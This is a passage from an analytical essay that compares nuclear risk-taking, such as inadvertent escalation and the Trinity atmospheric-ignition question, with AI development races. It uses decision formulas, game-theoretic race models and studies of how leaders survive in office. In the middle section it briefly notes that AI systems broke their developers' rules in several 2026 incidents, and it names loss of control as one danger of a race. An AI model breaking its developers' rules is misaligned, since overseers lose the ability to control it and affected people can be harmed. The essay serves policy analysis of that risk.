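In brinkmanship, a leader knowingly raises the risk of nuclear war. In *Inadvertent Escalation* (1991), the political scientist Barry Posen argued that leaders might also raise it unknowingly, because ordinary military operations could turn a conventional war between NATO and the Soviet Union nuclear. NATO's navies planned to hunt Soviet submarines in northern waters. Some of those submarines carried nuclear missiles, and sinking them would have weakened the Soviet nuclear deterrent. Soviet leaders might then have concluded that a nuclear attack was coming and felt pressure to use their weapons before they lost them, even though Western admirals were only following their plans.

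Fear can strengthen the effect. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether a small chance of attack could grow because each side fears the other's fear. A government that thinks its rival is nervous becomes more likely to strike first, which gives the rival more reason to be nervous.

The B-59 incident resembles, on a small scale, the inadvertent escalation Posen describes. The American crews were trying to make the submarine identify itself, and they didn't know how its captain was interpreting their signals. Inadvertent escalation is closer to an ordinary accident than brinkmanship is, because the leader chooses a conventional war or a naval search but may not know that this choice also creates a nuclear risk.

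### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

The physicists who built the first atomic bomb faced a possible accident that would have killed everyone. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic explosion could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. Fusion releases energy, which might heat the surrounding air enough for the reaction to spread. According to *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024), J. Robert Oppenheimer took a train to discuss the problem with Arthur Compton, who headed the project's laboratory in Chicago.

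The answer depends on a race between heating and cooling. Fusion adds energy to the hot air, while radiation carries energy away, mostly as X-rays that escape because air is transparent to them. The reaction can spread only if fusion adds energy faster than radiation removes it. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller called the ratio of losses to gains the safety factor. In symbols,

safety factor = rate of energy loss ÷ rate of energy production

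If this stays above 1 at every temperature that the bomb could produce, the burning dies out.

The physicists had no measurements of how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so in a secret report of 1946, a year after the first test, Konopinski, Marvin and Teller made assumptions that exaggerated the danger. In one calculation they assumed a constant chance of reaction based on the full size of the nuclei, although nuclei repel each other electrically and most would never get close enough to fuse. Even then, energy losses exceeded gains. The safety factor fell as the temperature rose, but they thought it would take bombs far larger than any under consideration to reach the dangerous conditions. They recommended further work because the argument was complex and had little experimental support.

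Hans Bethe, who led the theoretical work at Los Alamos, had reached the same result in 1942 with rougher estimates. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* later republished, Bethe (2020) also compared bombs with stars, where similar reactions run extremely slowly. He wrote that at the temperature inside the sun, hydrogen would take several million years to use up the carbon there.

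Physicists at Oak Ridge measured the reactions in the early 1950s. Wiescher and Langanke relate that fusion was less likely than Teller's group had assumed. For security reasons, nobody told the experimenters directly why the government wanted the numbers.

People still disagree about how sure anyone was before the first test, Trinity, in July 1945. Wiescher and Langanke write that without measurements the physicists could not call ignition impossible. But Bethe told Horgan in a 1991 interview, *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, that he had been completely certain, and that his only worry was a component he had helped to design. Teller wrote to Enrico Fermi in October 1945 that later bombs posed no such danger, but that the risk had been greater at the first test because the physicists were extrapolating further from known facts.

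The best-known number in the story, about three in a million, comes from a magazine article that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, seventeen years after Oppenheimer's visit. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reproduces her account. She wrote that Compton would have stopped the project if the chance of destroying the earth had been higher than that, and that the calculations put it slightly lower. She also quoted him as preferring Nazi rule to that risk. Bethe rejected the story, writing in the 1970s that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". He told Horgan that Compton had never seen the calculations.

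There are reasons to be careful with both men's accounts. Bethe's language hardened over the years. Soon after the war, according to Time, he was telling a Senate committee that ignition seemed "extremely unlikely". Buck's figure of three in a million rests on a conversation that she reported long after the events, and writers have garbled it since. Horgan gives it as one in three million, which is nine times smaller. The calculations described here compare rates of heating and cooling and do not yield a probability, so the figure would have to come from someone's judgement of how likely the calculations were to be wrong. It is therefore weak evidence of an official threshold.

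The episode is still a good example of people knowingly weighing an unintended harm to everyone, because they calculated the danger and continued only when the answer satisfied them. Albert Speer, Hitler's armaments minister, recalled a related worry in his memoirs. He wrote that the physicist Werner Heisenberg would not say whether a nuclear reaction could certainly be kept under control, and that Hitler disliked the idea of turning the earth into a glowing star. Inside Science attributes Germany's decision mainly to logistics, so the anecdote doesn't show that fear stopped the programme. But it does suggest that Hitler, who had started a world war, could still dislike a risk that included himself.

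### An unintended catastrophe and a deliberate race

An AI catastrophe can be unintended even when the decision to risk it is deliberate. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, said in a 2023 interview that the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation might be between 10% and 25%. Anthropic went on developing more capable systems. His range included misuse and conflict between states, so he must have thought an accident alone less likely. Even if accidents accounted for only one percentage point, that risk would be more than 3,000 times the limit that Buck attributed to Compton.

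Governments can choose to race as well. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a commission that advised the US Congress in 2024 to fund a programme like the Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence. They also quote President Trump's slogan that whoever wins AI wins. They see three dangers in a race: a rival may win, the competition may start a war, and people may lose control of the systems altogether. Losing control would harm everyone, including the winner. They doubt that China is racing towards superintelligence yet.

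A developer can reply that if he stopped, less careful rivals would build the same systems anyway, and that his staying in the race makes a disaster less likely. This may be correct, and if so it could justify his decision. But the decision is still deliberate, just as Kennedy's was when he believed that his alternatives were worse.

Danger serves a purpose in brinkmanship that it doesn't serve in an AI race. Kennedy's blockade put pressure on Khrushchev partly because it was dangerous. AI developers gain nothing from the chance that their own systems will go wrong, and would gladly remove it if doing so didn't slow them down. Khrushchev could end most of the danger by withdrawing his missiles, whereas a competitor who drops out of an AI race only gives the remaining developer more time to fix an unreliable system.

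### Whether anyone can know a contested risk

A sceptic could object that nobody knows the danger from AI the way a general knows about an enemy army, because AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it. They cite a 2023 review by Rose Hadshar, who found it hard to be very confident either that power-seeking AI poses a large existential risk or that it poses none. The political scientist James Fearon asks how anyone can usefully define a superintelligence that, by hypothesis, people can't yet conceive of. On this view, a developer who puts the risk at 10% is reporting a feeling, and it would be unfair to compare him with a leader who goes to war when he can see the danger.

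The objection exaggerates how much leaders know in a military crisis. According to the National Security Archive, American analysts seriously underestimated the number of Soviet troops in Cuba, and they had photographs of the nuclear warhead bunkers but failed to identify them. Nobody could have calculated the chance that Grechko would fail to find his commander. Kennedy knew there was a danger but not how large it was, and people still say that he knowingly risked war.

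Disagreement among experts doesn't reduce a risk to zero either. A leader who thinks optimists who say 0.1% and pessimists who say 20% are equally likely to be right should act on a probability of about 10%. Rendall and colleagues reply to Fearon that something hard to conceive of need not be improbable, citing viruses before modern medicine. AI systems have also broken their developers' rules, including in several incidents in 2026, so a developer can't claim that the basic problem is unimaginable.

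The comparison with Trinity is less reassuring for AI developers than it may seem. The physicists lacked good measurements, but they could assume exaggerated values for the unknowns and still find that a nuclear fire in the atmosphere would go out. No one has a comparable calculation for advanced AI, and that uncertainty is a reason to put less trust in a low estimate of its risk.

The objection succeeds for some leaders. When a probability is disputed, a leader can choose the estimate he likes, but an army at the border is much harder to argue away. Rendall and colleagues expect that policymakers without concrete evidence may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. A leader who sincerely does so isn't knowingly accepting the risk, even if he could have learned more by asking. He thinks the risk is close to zero, so we don't need his freedom from punishment or a taste for danger to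 explain why he goes ahead. Those mechanisms matter more for a leader who believes the warnings and continues.

The table therefore separates these two kinds of AI racing. It leaves out deliberate misuse of AI.

| Case | Is the harm intended? | Does the person who decides know about the risk? | Who bears the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invasion of Kuwait, 1990 | Yes | Yes, though he may misjudge the odds | Mainly the victim, then the attacker |
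| Blockade of Cuba, 1962 | No, the aim is to make the other side back down | Yes, but not how large it is | Both sides and much of the world |
| Shooting down the U-2, 1962 | The generals want to destroy the plane but not to start a war | The generals may know, but the two leaders don't make the decision | The pilot, and both sides if war follows |
| Conventional operations that threaten nuclear forces | The conventional harm is, the nuclear war isn't | Often not | Both sides and bystanders |
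| Trinity test, 1945 | No, as regards igniting the atmosphere | The physicists know the question and think the chance tiny or zero | Everyone |
| AI racing by someone who thinks disaster fairly likely | No | Yes, but its size is disputed | Everyone, including the developer |
| AI racing by someone who dismisses the warnings | No | No, although others have raised it | Everyone, including the developer |

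## Comparing the two gambles in numbers

One formula can describe both a leader who risks losing a war and a leader who risks an AI accident. Each goes ahead if he expects to gain more than he expects to lose:

(1 − p)·B > p·(D + a·q·R)

Here p is the leader's perceived chance of failure, and B is his gain from success compared with holding back. D is his direct loss from failure, which he suffers whether or not anyone blames him. The product a·q·R is the punishment he expects from his domestic audience. In this product, a is the chance of attribution (that people trace the failure to his decision), q is the chance that they then punish him, and R is his loss from that punishment.

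This is the earlier calculation for war, except that it leaves out the losses from fighting and splits the loss from defeat into two parts. The letters p and R also change meaning. In the war calculation, p was the chance of winning and R was the gain from winning.

Collecting the terms in p gives B > p·(B + D + a·q·R), so the highest risk the leader will accept is

B / (B + D + a·q·R)

Regime type affects only q. A personalist leader's small q raises his limit, but only slightly if people are unlikely to trace the failure to him or if D is much larger than any punishment.

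### A lost war, a limited accident and a catastrophe

All the inputs below are illustrative. B, a leader's gain from success, is 1, and R, his loss from punishment, is 4. For a personalist leader, q is 0.125, which comes from Weeks's figure for how often such leaders lost office after a defeat. For a constrained leader, whom either voters or an elite can remove, q is 0.7, which is an assumption.

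| Failure | D | a | Highest acceptable risk, personalist leader | Highest acceptable risk, constrained leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A lost war | 0.2 | 1 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| A limited AI accident | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| An AI catastrophe that also destroys the leader | 20 | 0 | 0.048 | 0.048 |

Everyone knows who ordered the war, so a is 1. The personalist leader expects a punishment of 0.125 × 4 = 0.5, so he will fight if his chance of losing is no more than 1/1.7, or about 59%. The constrained leader expects a punishment of 2.8, which lowers his limit to 1/4, or 25%.

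In the limited accident, a system does serious damage but the country and its government survive. Only one such accident in five is traced to the leader. The personalist leader behaves much as he did in war, because he never had much punishment to fear. The constrained leader's limit nearly doubles, and this loss of caution removes most of the difference between the two.

This change occurs because people cannot always trace the accident to the leader. If they could, the limits would be 0.50 and 0.23, almost as far apart as in war. Attribution hardly matters in the catastrophe, because a punishment worth 2.8 adds little to a direct loss of 20. Even setting a to 1 would give limits of 0.047 and 0.042. Better investigations could therefore restore the difference between regimes for limited accidents, but not for a disaster that kills the leader.

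The catastrophe limit depends mostly on D. A leader who expected to survive the disaster and stay in power might put D at 2, which would make his limit 0.33, seven times as high. Even with the low limit, both leaders would accept a risk of nearly one in twenty of destroying themselves, which isn't cautious by any ordinary standard.

The war result is sensitive to R, which could be high for a dictator because he can lose his freedom or his life along with his office. The personalist leader's limit for war falls below the constrained leader's 0.25 once his R passes 22.4, and at an R of 40 it would be 0.16. A higher R would not change the catastrophe limits, because nobody would be left to punish either leader.

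### When two leaders believe different numbers

The formula uses perceived risk, so two leaders with the same limit can still behave differently. Suppose the true chance of a catastrophe is 0.08. A constrained leader whose scientists tell him so will stop, because 0.08 is above the limit of 0.048. A personalist leader whose officials report 0.02 will go ahead. He expects a gain of 0.98 × 1 − 0.02 × 20 = 0.58, but at the true risk the project's expected value is 0.92 × 1 − 0.08 × 20 = −0.68.

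If his officials always report a quarter of the true danger, he accepts true risks of up to 0.19. Understating the danger by a factor of only about 2.4 would reproduce the ratio between the two leaders' limits in the war example.

This difference comes from the reports, not from q. A democratic leader who received the same report of 0.02 would make the same mistake. Regime type would predict risk-taking in AI only if personalist leaders received more distorted reports than constrained leaders did.

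### Losses that fall on others

D covers only what the leader loses. A hazard externality is the part of the danger that a developer creates for others and leaves out of its own calculation. Suppose everyone else would lose 980 in total from a catastrophe and gain nothing from success. A leader who counted their losses as his own would set D at 1,000 and accept a risk of about 0.001. Both leaders in the table accept a risk nearly 50 times as high.

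This result depends heavily on the assumption that others gain nothing. If everyone else would gain 49 from success, total gains would be 50 and total losses 1,000, and the right limit would be 0.048 again. The leader takes too much risk for the world when his share of the gains is larger than his share of the losses. This is plausibly true of a company that would own the most valuable product in history and of a government that hopes for lasting military superiority.

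### Adding a rival

If a leader holds back, a rival may finish first. Let L be the leader's loss if a rival's project succeeds, and let z be the chance that the rival's system causes a catastrophe. In the examples, L is 1, D is still 20, and a is 0, which removes punishment from the formula. The leader assumes that the rival will go ahead either way, and that he himself will win if he races.

If he stays out, he loses D if the rival's system fails and L if it works, which gives him

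−z·D − (1 − z)·L

What he expects from racing depends on whether his own project adds to the rival's danger or replaces it.

**Both systems can fail.** Suppose each project is dangerous in its own right, and the two fail independently. Everyone survives with probability (1 − p)(1 − z), so racing gives the leader

(1 − p)(1 − z)·B − [1 − (1 − p)(1 − z)]·D

Racing is better than staying out if

(1 − p)(1 − z)·(B + D) > (1 − z)·(D − L)

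The factor 1 − z appears on both sides and cancels, which leaves

p < (B + L)/(B + D) = 2/21, or about 0.095

Having a rival doubles the limit, from 0.048 to 0.095, but only because losing the race would leave the leader worse off. The danger of the rival's system doesn't affect the limit, because that system may destroy the leader whether or not he races.

The cancellation is exact when the two systems' hazards (their failure rates) add, which means their survival probabilities multiply. People often add small probabilities directly instead, which leaves a factor of 1 − z in the answer. With z at 0.2, the limit would then be 0.076.

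**Only the winner's system can fail.** Now suppose the first developer to finish can stop the other, or that a system is dangerous only once somebody completes and uses it. If the leader wins, the rival's danger disappears. Racing gives him (1 − p)·B − p·D, and this is better than staying out if

p < z + (1 − z)·(B + L)/(B + D)

If the rival's risk, z, is 0.2, the limit is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.095, or about 0.28. The limit is the rival's risk plus a margin, which is positive unless the rival is certain to fail. A developer who thinks his system is safer than his rival's will therefore race, however dangerous he thinks it is. A developer will also race if he thinks his system is more dangerous than his rival's by less than the margin.

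Two developers could each estimate their own risk at 0.15 and the other's at 0.2, though they can't both be right about who is safer. If only the winner's system can fail, both race, but if both systems can fail, each stops even if he expects the other to continue, because his own risk is above the limit of 0.095.

The developer's argument that less careful rivals would continue without him is therefore much stronger if winning removes the danger they pose than if they carry on anyway. With an even chance that winning stops the rival's system in time, the limit falls between those two cases, at about 0.20.

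The limits also fall if the leader isn't sure of winning, because he takes on the whole danger of his own project for only a chance of the prize. If he has a 50% chance of finishing first, the limit when both systems can fail is 0.05, barely higher than with no rival.

L matters as much as p. If a leader thinks a rival's victory would be as bad for him as the catastrophe, L equals D, the limit reaches 1, and he will race at any risk. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) makes this argument in words, using the Cold War arms build-up to illustrate how competition makes people more willing to risk extinction than defeat.

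Punishment can also return through L, the loss from losing the race. A domestic audience may be unable to explain an AI accident but still able to see that another country has won. Suppose it always blames the leader for losing, and q and R stay the same. L is then 1.5 for the personalist leader and 3.8 for the constrained leader. If both systems can fail, their risk limits are 0.12 and 0.23, respectively. The constrained leader therefore accepts about twice as much risk, the reverse of the pattern in war.

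### Who suffers in published models of the race

Economists and game theorists have built more careful models, in which the rival responds instead of simply going ahead. The players are firms, teams or whole countries, and none has a domestic audience that could remove its leader. The models can help explain why developers race, but they don't compare regimes.

The best-known early model of an AI race comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016). *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates it with equations. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the highest score wins. The winner's safety is the probability of avoiding disaster. A disaster leaves every team with nothing, and a team that loses without a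 disaster gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, a team doesn't mind losing, and if e is 1, losing is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the strongest is ahead of the second by a lead of Δ. The second team could overtake by choosing slightly less than the leader's safety minus Δ. It has no reason to do so if that would give it no more than losing does, and the two are equal when

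safety − Δ = (1 − e)·safety, so safety = Δ/e

With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the winner chooses a safety of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and enmity of 0.2, the chance is 50%. If the lead is at least as large as enmity, the winner chooses complete safety. If the teams are level, each keeps reducing its safety below the other's until neither takes any precautions.

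This is the earlier case in which only the winner's system can fail, except that enmity takes the place of L. Putting the earlier payoffs on Armstrong's scale, where disaster is worth 0 and victory 1, gives e = (B + L)/(B + D), or 0.095. Although this is quite low, two evenly matched teams would still reduce safety to zero, because each would rather win with a slightly more dangerous system than lose to one that is almost as dangerous.

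Anything that makes losing less painful therefore reduces the danger. Bova and his co-authors study a pledge by firms to give away part of any enormous profits. If firms pledged half the prize to causes that all of them valued as highly as winning, enmity would halve and the winner's safety would double, up to its maximum of 1. They also report Armstrong's finding that the risk of disaster can rise when teams know more about each other's capabilities, and so about who is ahead. Knowing more about how dangerous the technology is could have the opposite effect.

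*To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) starts from a private risk. A developer who ignores safety works s times as fast as a careful one, but with some probability he suffers a setback and loses everything he has gained. The setback doesn't affect his careful rival's gains. The model's players imitate whoever does well, so they don't need to calculate anything.

The payoff table in a follow-up paper, *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020), makes the main results easy to derive for a short race, where the final prize matters far more than earnings along the way. Two careful developers share the prize, while two careless ones share it s times as fast, but each keeps its share only with probability 1 − p. Both do better by being careful if (1 − p)·s < 1, that is, if p > 1 − 1/s.

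Carefulness spreads by imitation only at a higher level of risk, because a careless developer who meets a careful one takes the whole prize and leaves the careful one almost nothing. If a developer is equally likely to meet either type, being careful earns more only when p is greater than 1 − 1/(3s). If carelessness makes development 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 0.33 and 0.78. Between them, carelessness spreads even though everyone would be better off careful. Below 0.33, taking the risk is better for the developers as a group, so rules that prevent it would make them worse off.

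A private setback resembles a lost war more than a shared catastrophe, because in both cases most of the harm falls on the person who gambled. Han and his co-authors report that the thresholds stay the same when race participants share the setback. But the lower threshold comes from comparing benefits to developers, so it would be a poor basis for policy if an accident could also kill people outside the race.

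### Whether more danger slows the race

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any moment. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or the readiness of institutions, advances at a steady rate g, below the firms' top speed of 1. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of the threshold, both firms face the same chance of a disaster that would end their profits forever. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China.

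Each firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's. The outcome depends on an average hazard, which summarises how dangerous it would be for both to race from the safety threshold onwards:

- If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), neither firm can hold the other to a safe pace, because racing pays both of them more than permanent restraint.
- If it is between (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, both racing and restraint are stable, and the firms do what they expect each other to do.
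- If it is above (1 − g)α, restraint is stable but racing is not, since a leading firm would gain by slowing down even against a rival who never does.

When α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. In an example with a hazard of 0.9, a leading firm that slows down while its rival keeps racing earns 0.3396 per unit of initial profits, compared with 0.3448 if it races too. This loss of only 1.5% is enough to keep both firms racing, although each would prefer that both were restrained.

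More danger therefore makes restraint easier, as it does in the simple rule. But Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms know the hazard exactly. Leaders who mistook a high hazard for a low one would race as if it were low. Secrecy also makes restraint harder. If firms can hide a new model until they release it, a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before the other responds. In the middle range, restraint may survive only if the other firm can respond quickly.

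In this model, a patient firm is more restrained because it gives more weight to the danger that builds up later in a race. A dictator who expects to rule for decades might be more patient, and therefore more careful, than a prime minister facing an election next year. That is an inference from a model of firms, and it would not hold for a dictator who expected a coup.

The simple rule also leaves out the option of waiting. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a 2022 working paper by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, includes it. Fudenberg and Koh describe the paper as a dynamic race to implement a risky technology in which waiting allows further learning. In an invented example, a leader facing a 0.04 risk of catastrophe is under his limit of 0.048 and can expect a gain of 0.16 by going ahead now. If waiting a year would cut the risk to 0.02 but reduce the prize by a tenth, he can expect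 a gain of 0.48 by waiting. But if there is a one-in-four chance that a perfectly safe rival would win during that year, his expected gain from waiting falls to 0.11, and he does better to go ahead now.

Competition seems to change behaviour in experiments as well as in mathematical models. In the laboratory race reported in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often.

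### How much faster competing labs go

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, the economist Li Gan (2026) tries to estimate how much competition speeds up development, and why. Gan considers three labs during a takeoff period, which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab divides its computing power between customers, safety research and research on more capable systems. Safety knowledge accumulates over time, so a slower lab knows more about safety when it reaches each new level of capability, but it also spends longer exposed to the dangers of each level.

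In Gan's main scenario, the three racing labs put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If one rule set the same share for all three to maximise their joint payoff, that share would be 0.06%, and they would finish in 69 months with about a 6% probability of catastrophe.

Gan explains the difference by asking how much safer one more month of delay has to make the industry before a lab accepts it. He measures this as a cut in cumulative hazard, which is the monthly hazard added up over the whole period. Under the common rule, a cut of 0.25% is enough, to make up for receiving the rewards a month later. A racing lab requires about 8.3%, which has three parts:

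- 0.25% compensates for the later rewards, as under the common rule.
- 0.50% comes from the hazard externality. With three labs, each counts only a third of the danger that its speed adds, so the cut has to be three times as large before it is worth a month to that lab alone.
- 7.5% comes from the contest. A lab that waits while the others don't is less likely to win the commercial prize.

The contest and the externality reinforce each other, so these parts don't translate directly into shares of the risk. A lab that counts only a third of the danger responds three times as strongly to every private reward for speed, including the chance of the prize. Gan therefore removes the contest and the externality in both orders. Removing the contest first lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 12%, while removing the externality first lowers it to 33%. The table shows how much of the gap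 between racing and the common rule he attributes to the contest, both in his main scenario and in a less dangerous one.

| | Racing labs face a 75% risk | Racing labs face a 25% risk |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between racing and the common rule | 69 percentage points | 21 percentage points |
| Contest's share if removed first | 91% | 69% |
| Contest's share if removed second | 39% | 20% |
| Average of the two orders | 65% | 44% |

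On average, the contest matters more than the externality at the higher level of danger and less at the lower level. The largest figure, 91%, is the least informative by itself, because removing the contest first also removes any effect that requires both forces.

Gan says his numbers describe a scenario and don't estimate any lab's real risk. The 18 months and the 75% come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. He also assumes that racing labs put half their computing power into capability research, and sets the strength of the contest to produce that result. Delay and the externality together account for only 0.75% of the 8.3% required, so the contest has to account for the rest. He has shown that if labs really behave this way, something besides delay and the externality must explain such fast racing, but he hasn't measured the commercial prize independently.

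The explanation fails if racing carries a risk below about 11.8%, because delay and the externality alone would then push labs past the assumed 50%, and no strength of contest would be consistent with that figure. Gan cites surveys of AI researchers that give median probabilities of 5% to 10%. Those estimates are for AI development in general, and a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous. Even so, someone who shares the typical researcher's view has little reason to accept Gan's division between the two forces.

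His estimate of the externality is also too small for most policy purposes, because it includes the danger that each lab imposes on the other two but not what the public would lose. A common rule that maximised the labs' joint payoff could still be too risky for everyone else.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe assume that changing one agent's behaviour often barely changes the level of risk. Gan's result is a little more hopeful. If one lab slows to 0.06% by itself, the other two slow from 50% to 35%, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%. That reduction is about 27% of what the same speed limit would achieve if it bound all three labs. The White House accord of September 2026 doesn't contain a speed limit.

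### From labs to governments

In Gan's model of labs, hazards add, so a rival's danger doesn't affect how fast each lab chooses to go, as in the simple case where both systems can fail. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, then compares two assumptions about when the danger ends in a race between countries. In one, the first country to finish ends the danger from both, perhaps by intervening against the other. In the other, each country's project remains dangerous until it is complete. Under the first assumption, the probability of catastrophe is 80% if both countries race and 7% if they jointly pause for 24 months. Under the second, it is 79% even with the same pause. Gan notes that he assumes the first arrival ends the danger, and that his model doesn't establish this.

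The same paper contains a simple game between two governments. Each values survival at 1 and complete control of the technology at 4, and expects half the control if both pause or both advance. The probability of catastrophe is 10% if both pause, 20% if one advances and 40% if both do. Advancing costs 0.8 and pausing costs 0.2. A government's payoffs are then:

| | The other government pauses | The other government advances |
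|---|---|---|
| It pauses | 0.9 × 3 − 0.2 = 2.5 | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.6 |
| It advances | 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2 | 0.6 × 3 − 0.8 = 1.0 |

Each government does better by advancing than by pausing, whatever the other does, although both would prefer a joint pause to a race. This is a prisoner's dilemma, which is why Gan thinks an agreement would need monitoring.

Gan acknowledges that the values of 1 and 4 are not based on evidence, and the dilemma depends on them. If control were worth only as much as survival, a government whose rival paused would get 1.15 by pausing too and 0.8 by advancing. If its rival advanced, it would get 0.6 by pausing and 0.1 by advancing. Pausing would then be better in either case, even without monitoring. With the other inputs unchanged, the dilemma appears only if control is worth more than about 2.7 times as much as survival. A ruler who wants to dominate his rivals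 might value control that highly, and so might one who fears being dominated, but Gan gives both governments the same values.

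## Testing escape from punishment

Weeks argues that personalist leaders start more wars partly because nobody at home can punish them for losing. This mechanism would make personalist and constrained leaders behave differently over AI only if constrained leaders expected to be punished for an AI accident. For that punishment to happen, people would have to notice the failure and trace it to the leader's decisions, and enough of them would have to survive it, care about it and have a way to remove the leader.

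Each step counts only if the earlier ones have happened, so the chances multiply:

chance of punishment = noticed × traced × survive and care × able to remove

Suppose that after a lost war the first three chances are each 0.9, and that the last is 0.8 for a constrained leader and 0.1 for a personalist one. With these invented numbers, the constrained leader has a 58% chance of being punished and the personalist leader has a 7% chance. If people can trace only one AI accident in five to the leader, those chances fall to 13% and 2%. The constrained leader is still eight times as likely to be punished, but his risk is much lower than after a lost war.

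In war, regime type mainly affects the last step. With AI, it may affect the first two as well. In a democracy, journalists, courts and opposition parties can uncover the cause of an accident that a censored press would never report. In an autocracy whose elite can remove the leader, a politburo may learn privately what went wrong, and it doesn't need proof that would satisfy a court.

### Where an AI accident breaks the chain

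A failed invasion is usually obvious within weeks or months, but an AI system might do harm for years before anyone noticed. For example, it might write subtly insecure software that hospitals and power stations then used. The company that first found the fault might keep quiet about it.

Delay also affects who is in office when the harm appears. In *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters*, Quiroz Flores and Smith (2013) studied 1,111 national leaders and found that the median leader lasted 2.6 years, so harm that surfaced five years after a decision would usually appear under a successor. In *Climate Impacts, Political Institutions, and Leader Survival*, Smirnov, Steinwand and colleagues see the same difficulty with slow environmental damage, which may result from earlier governments' policies. A personalist ruler who stays for decades is more likely to still be in office when the harm appears,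 but nobody can remove him.

It can be hard to blame a politician even for a quick and visible failure. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, had welcomed Uber's self-driving cars and regulated them lightly. After one of the cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018, he suspended the company's tests, and he won re-election that November. Prosecutors later decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and only the safety driver faced charges. One death was never likely to decide a state election, but the case shows how many people can be involved between a politician's decision to permit a technology and the harm it does.

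Governments that leave AI to private firms can therefore blame the firms. A state programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project would make it easier to hold the leader responsible, because the leader would have announced it, funded it and claimed the credit. A dictator can still blame his scientists, but a democracy with private laboratories could protect its leader from blame better than an autocracy with a national project.

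A leader can also blame another country. In March 2020 a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman suggested that the US Army might have brought the new coronavirus to Wuhan, while President Trump blamed China. Scientists still disagree about where the virus came from. Blaming another country could be even easier after an AI failure, since a system that shuts down a power grid by mistake may look much like one that a foreign agency has hacked. The developer or the government would control the computer logs that hold the evidence, and people who believe the failure was sabotage may rally round their leader instead of removing him.

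There is some evidence that unclear responsibility protects incumbents. In *Natural Disasters and Government Turnover*, Ahlerup (2013) examined 212 competitive elections for the chief executive in 58 countries between 1976 and 2007. Natural disasters made a change of governing party more likely, but the effect was smaller where several parties shared power. Ahlerup finds this consistent with voters punishing more readily when they know whom to blame. Coalitions differ from single-party governments in other ways, so the result is only suggestive.

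### Leaders' survival after natural disasters

Data on floods, storms and earthquakes can partly substitute for data on AI catastrophes. As with an AI accident, the leader doesn't want the harm and could have reduced it by preparing. But natural disasters are easier to notice than many AI failures would be, and harder to blame on a leader because nobody decides to cause them.

Quiroz Flores and Smith classify governments by the size of the winning coalition, the supporters a leader needs to stay in power. A democratic leader needs millions of voters, and the cheapest way to please that many people is with policies that benefit everyone, such as flood defences. A dictator who depends on a few hundred people does better to pay them directly. He can compensate them individually if a flood ruins their houses, and he has little reason to care how many other people die.

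To test this, they combined a database of disasters with the dates on which leaders entered and left office between 1961 and 2004. They estimated the hazard of removal, which is the rate at which leaders lose office among those who still hold it. In their main model, disasters multiply a leader's usual hazard by e^x. For the smallest and largest coalitions respectively, their coefficients give

x = 0.0386·n + 0.0082·ln(deaths + 1)

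x = −0.0145·n + 0.0719·ln(deaths + 1)

where n is the number of disasters in the year. The table shows what these formulas imply, with 1 standing for a year without disasters.

| Disasters in the year | Hazard multiplier, smallest coalitions (autocracies) | Hazard multiplier, largest coalitions (democracies) |
|---|---|---|
| Five, no deaths | 1.21 | 0.93 |
| Five, 100 deaths | 1.26 | 1.30 |
| Five, 10,000 deaths | 1.31 | 1.80 |

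Deaths in a disaster put democratic leaders at risk but make little difference to autocrats, who are threatened by the disaster itself, however many people it kills. Quiroz Flores and Smith think autocrats are at risk because disasters crowd angry people together and weaken the police, which makes protest easier. After Cyclone Nargis struck Burma in 2008, the ruling junta stopped survivors from seeking help in larger towns, and within a week soldiers were breaking up makeshift camps. Most AI accidents would not fill camps with homeless people, so autocrats might escape even this danger.

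The contrast is less certain than it looks in the table. Deaths have a statistically significant effect only in democracies, but the difference between the two effects is not itself significant in the main model (0.0637, standard error 0.050). Years with 10,000 deaths are also very rare in democracies (about 0.21% of cases), so the figure of 1.80 relies heavily on the assumption that risk rises with the logarithm of deaths, and extending it to millions of deaths would be guesswork.

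The study in effect compares democracies with autocracies of every kind, because a regime with a small coalition is not necessarily personalist. Military regimes, for example, generally get the lowest score for coalition size, although in Weeks's scheme the officers of a junta can remove its leader.

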